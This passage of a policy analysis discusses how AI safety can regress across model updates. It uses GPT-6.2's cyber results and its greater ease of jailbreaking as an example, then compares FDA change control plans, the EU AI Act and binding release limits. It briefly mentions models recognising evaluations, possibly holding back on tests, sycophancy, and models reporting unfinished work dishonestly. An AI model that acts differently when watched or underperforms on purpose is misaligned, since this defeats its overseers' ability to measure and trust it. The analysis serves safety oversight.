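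GPT-6.2 is an example of a deliberate trade between usefulness and safety. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test with recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. The new Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on high-risk requests. It acknowledged that this would obstruct some legitimate security research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

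The same release also had an unintended loss, as early tests showed that both models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the problem plainly but judges that the change only partly fixed it.

Comparisons between versions are becoming harder to interpret because newer models more often recognize when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, it may match the previous version's safety score but behave worse in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test might also get a lower capability score. OpenAI's first set of biological tests showed a slight decline, while a separate evaluation by Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi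 suspects that the model held back on some tests, but the two evaluations may have measured different skills. He also wishes OpenAI were more curious about why scores fell.

### What the safety frameworks limit

The major developers have written frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, and these deal mainly with new dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grew out of a similar idea. Because thresholds of this kind depend on what a model can do, an update can stay below them even if it refuses less, or reports its work less honestly, than the version it replaces.

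The frameworks can still limit some regressions indirectly. Once a model crosses a threshold, its safeguards have to be good enough for that level of danger, so a large fall in jailbreak resistance could block its release. But this only sets a minimum, so a model that starts above it can still get worse. If a company requires a model to refuse 80% of the requests in a jailbreak test, one that refuses 91.5% could lose 11.5 points over several updates without breaking the rule. A limit on how far each version can fall below the best earlier one would catch the decline much sooner.

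Developers do use some relative checks. OpenAI retests its safeguards against jailbreaks testers have already found, which should catch the return of a known fault. Since the incidents of summer 2026, it has also asked for more evidence before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2, says a model must pass a safety review to reach each new stage. The company also uses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

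These rules are stricter than those of April 2025, but they still depend on the company's own judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient. That dependence has since become a more pressing concern. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI and Anthropic employees, some unreleased models are both more capable and harder to control, and may never reach the public. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases by 24 November, and OpenAI had begun offering another version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT on 23 November.

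### Change control plans for medical devices

The clearest formal scheme I found comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. Applying each time would be slow for AI software that improves with each new batch of data. So in December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

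The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the software on data from a new type of scanner. They have to keep the device within its intended use.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and install the new version. It includes the acceptance criteria for each change. If a version fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install it.
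- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the protocol controls the risks. It compares the changed device with the original, and also considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The law also protects later products from losses that add up over repeated updates. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorized, so the new device can't inherit a slow decline.

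An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows users how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, before the law existed, and a year later drew attention to the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists found the pictures good enough to judge the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 237 patients (98.8%) and the size of the right ventricle in 222 (92.5%).

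The FDA's regulation for this type of software requires a protocol for future changes, with measures, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis. Suppose that a retrained version produced better pictures of the left ventricle but worse ones of the right. (This case and its numbers are invented.) A protocol could protect imaging of the right ventricle by allowing a loss of at most 2 points. If the manufacturer couldn't show that the loss was within this limit, it would have to keep the old version, however much the other pictures had improved. Under the earlier non-inferiority calculation, showing this would take several hundred scans even if few results changed, so 240 patients would not be enough.

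The manufacturer proposes the criteria for its device, and the FDA decides whether they are adequate rather than setting one margin for all devices. Because both sides agree on the criteria before the test, the manufacturer can't relax them later to save a promising update.

Such a plan would be harder to write for a chatbot. Heart ultrasound software has one intended use and a few measurable results, while people use ChatGPT for programming, medical questions and marriage advice. No list could cover everything an update might damage, but a plan could still cover a few safety properties, such as refusing the most harmful requests and honestly reporting unfinished work.

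### The European provision

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that companies use to screen job applicants, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements, or a change to its intended purpose.

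Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant with the Act.

This provision is less demanding than the American scheme. It requires a description of the changes and of how the system will stay compliant, but not a protocol with acceptance criteria for each change. For many high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the plan. General-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT come under a separate part of the Act, and this exception would matter to them mainly when someone builds them into a high-risk system.

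### Binding limits or free judgement?

The strongest argument for binding limits is that a company under commercial pressure can always find a reason to release a product it has already paid to build. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but objects that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The next decision might be to release, and outsiders would have little chance to object.

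Companies also have a stake in how limits are written. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe accepts that many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere, but points out that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A company could favour a limit that its own models already meet and that its rivals would find expensive to test. This is a reason for someone else to set the limits, though a regulator would still depend on developers for much of the technical evidence.

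One argument against binding limits is that they cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. A limit on every capability OpenAI tested in April 2025 would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because nobody was testing for sycophancy. The mistake was to trust the scores over the judgement of the people who noticed something wrong. A rigid rule can also block a sensible trade-off. If OpenAI had promised that its models would never become less helpful with security work, it could not have tightened the restrictions on GPT-6.2 without breaking that promise.

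I think these objections are good reasons to keep the list of binding limits short and let people use their judgement to add to it, but much weaker reasons to let them override a limit after seeing the results. A tester who is uneasy about a candidate should be able to stop it even if it passes every test, since this usually just causes a delay, but a manager who likes a candidate should not be able to release it after it fails a limit on a serious harm. The FDA scheme allows tradeoffs under such a rule, because a manufacturer that wants to accept a larger loss can apply for new permission and explain why.
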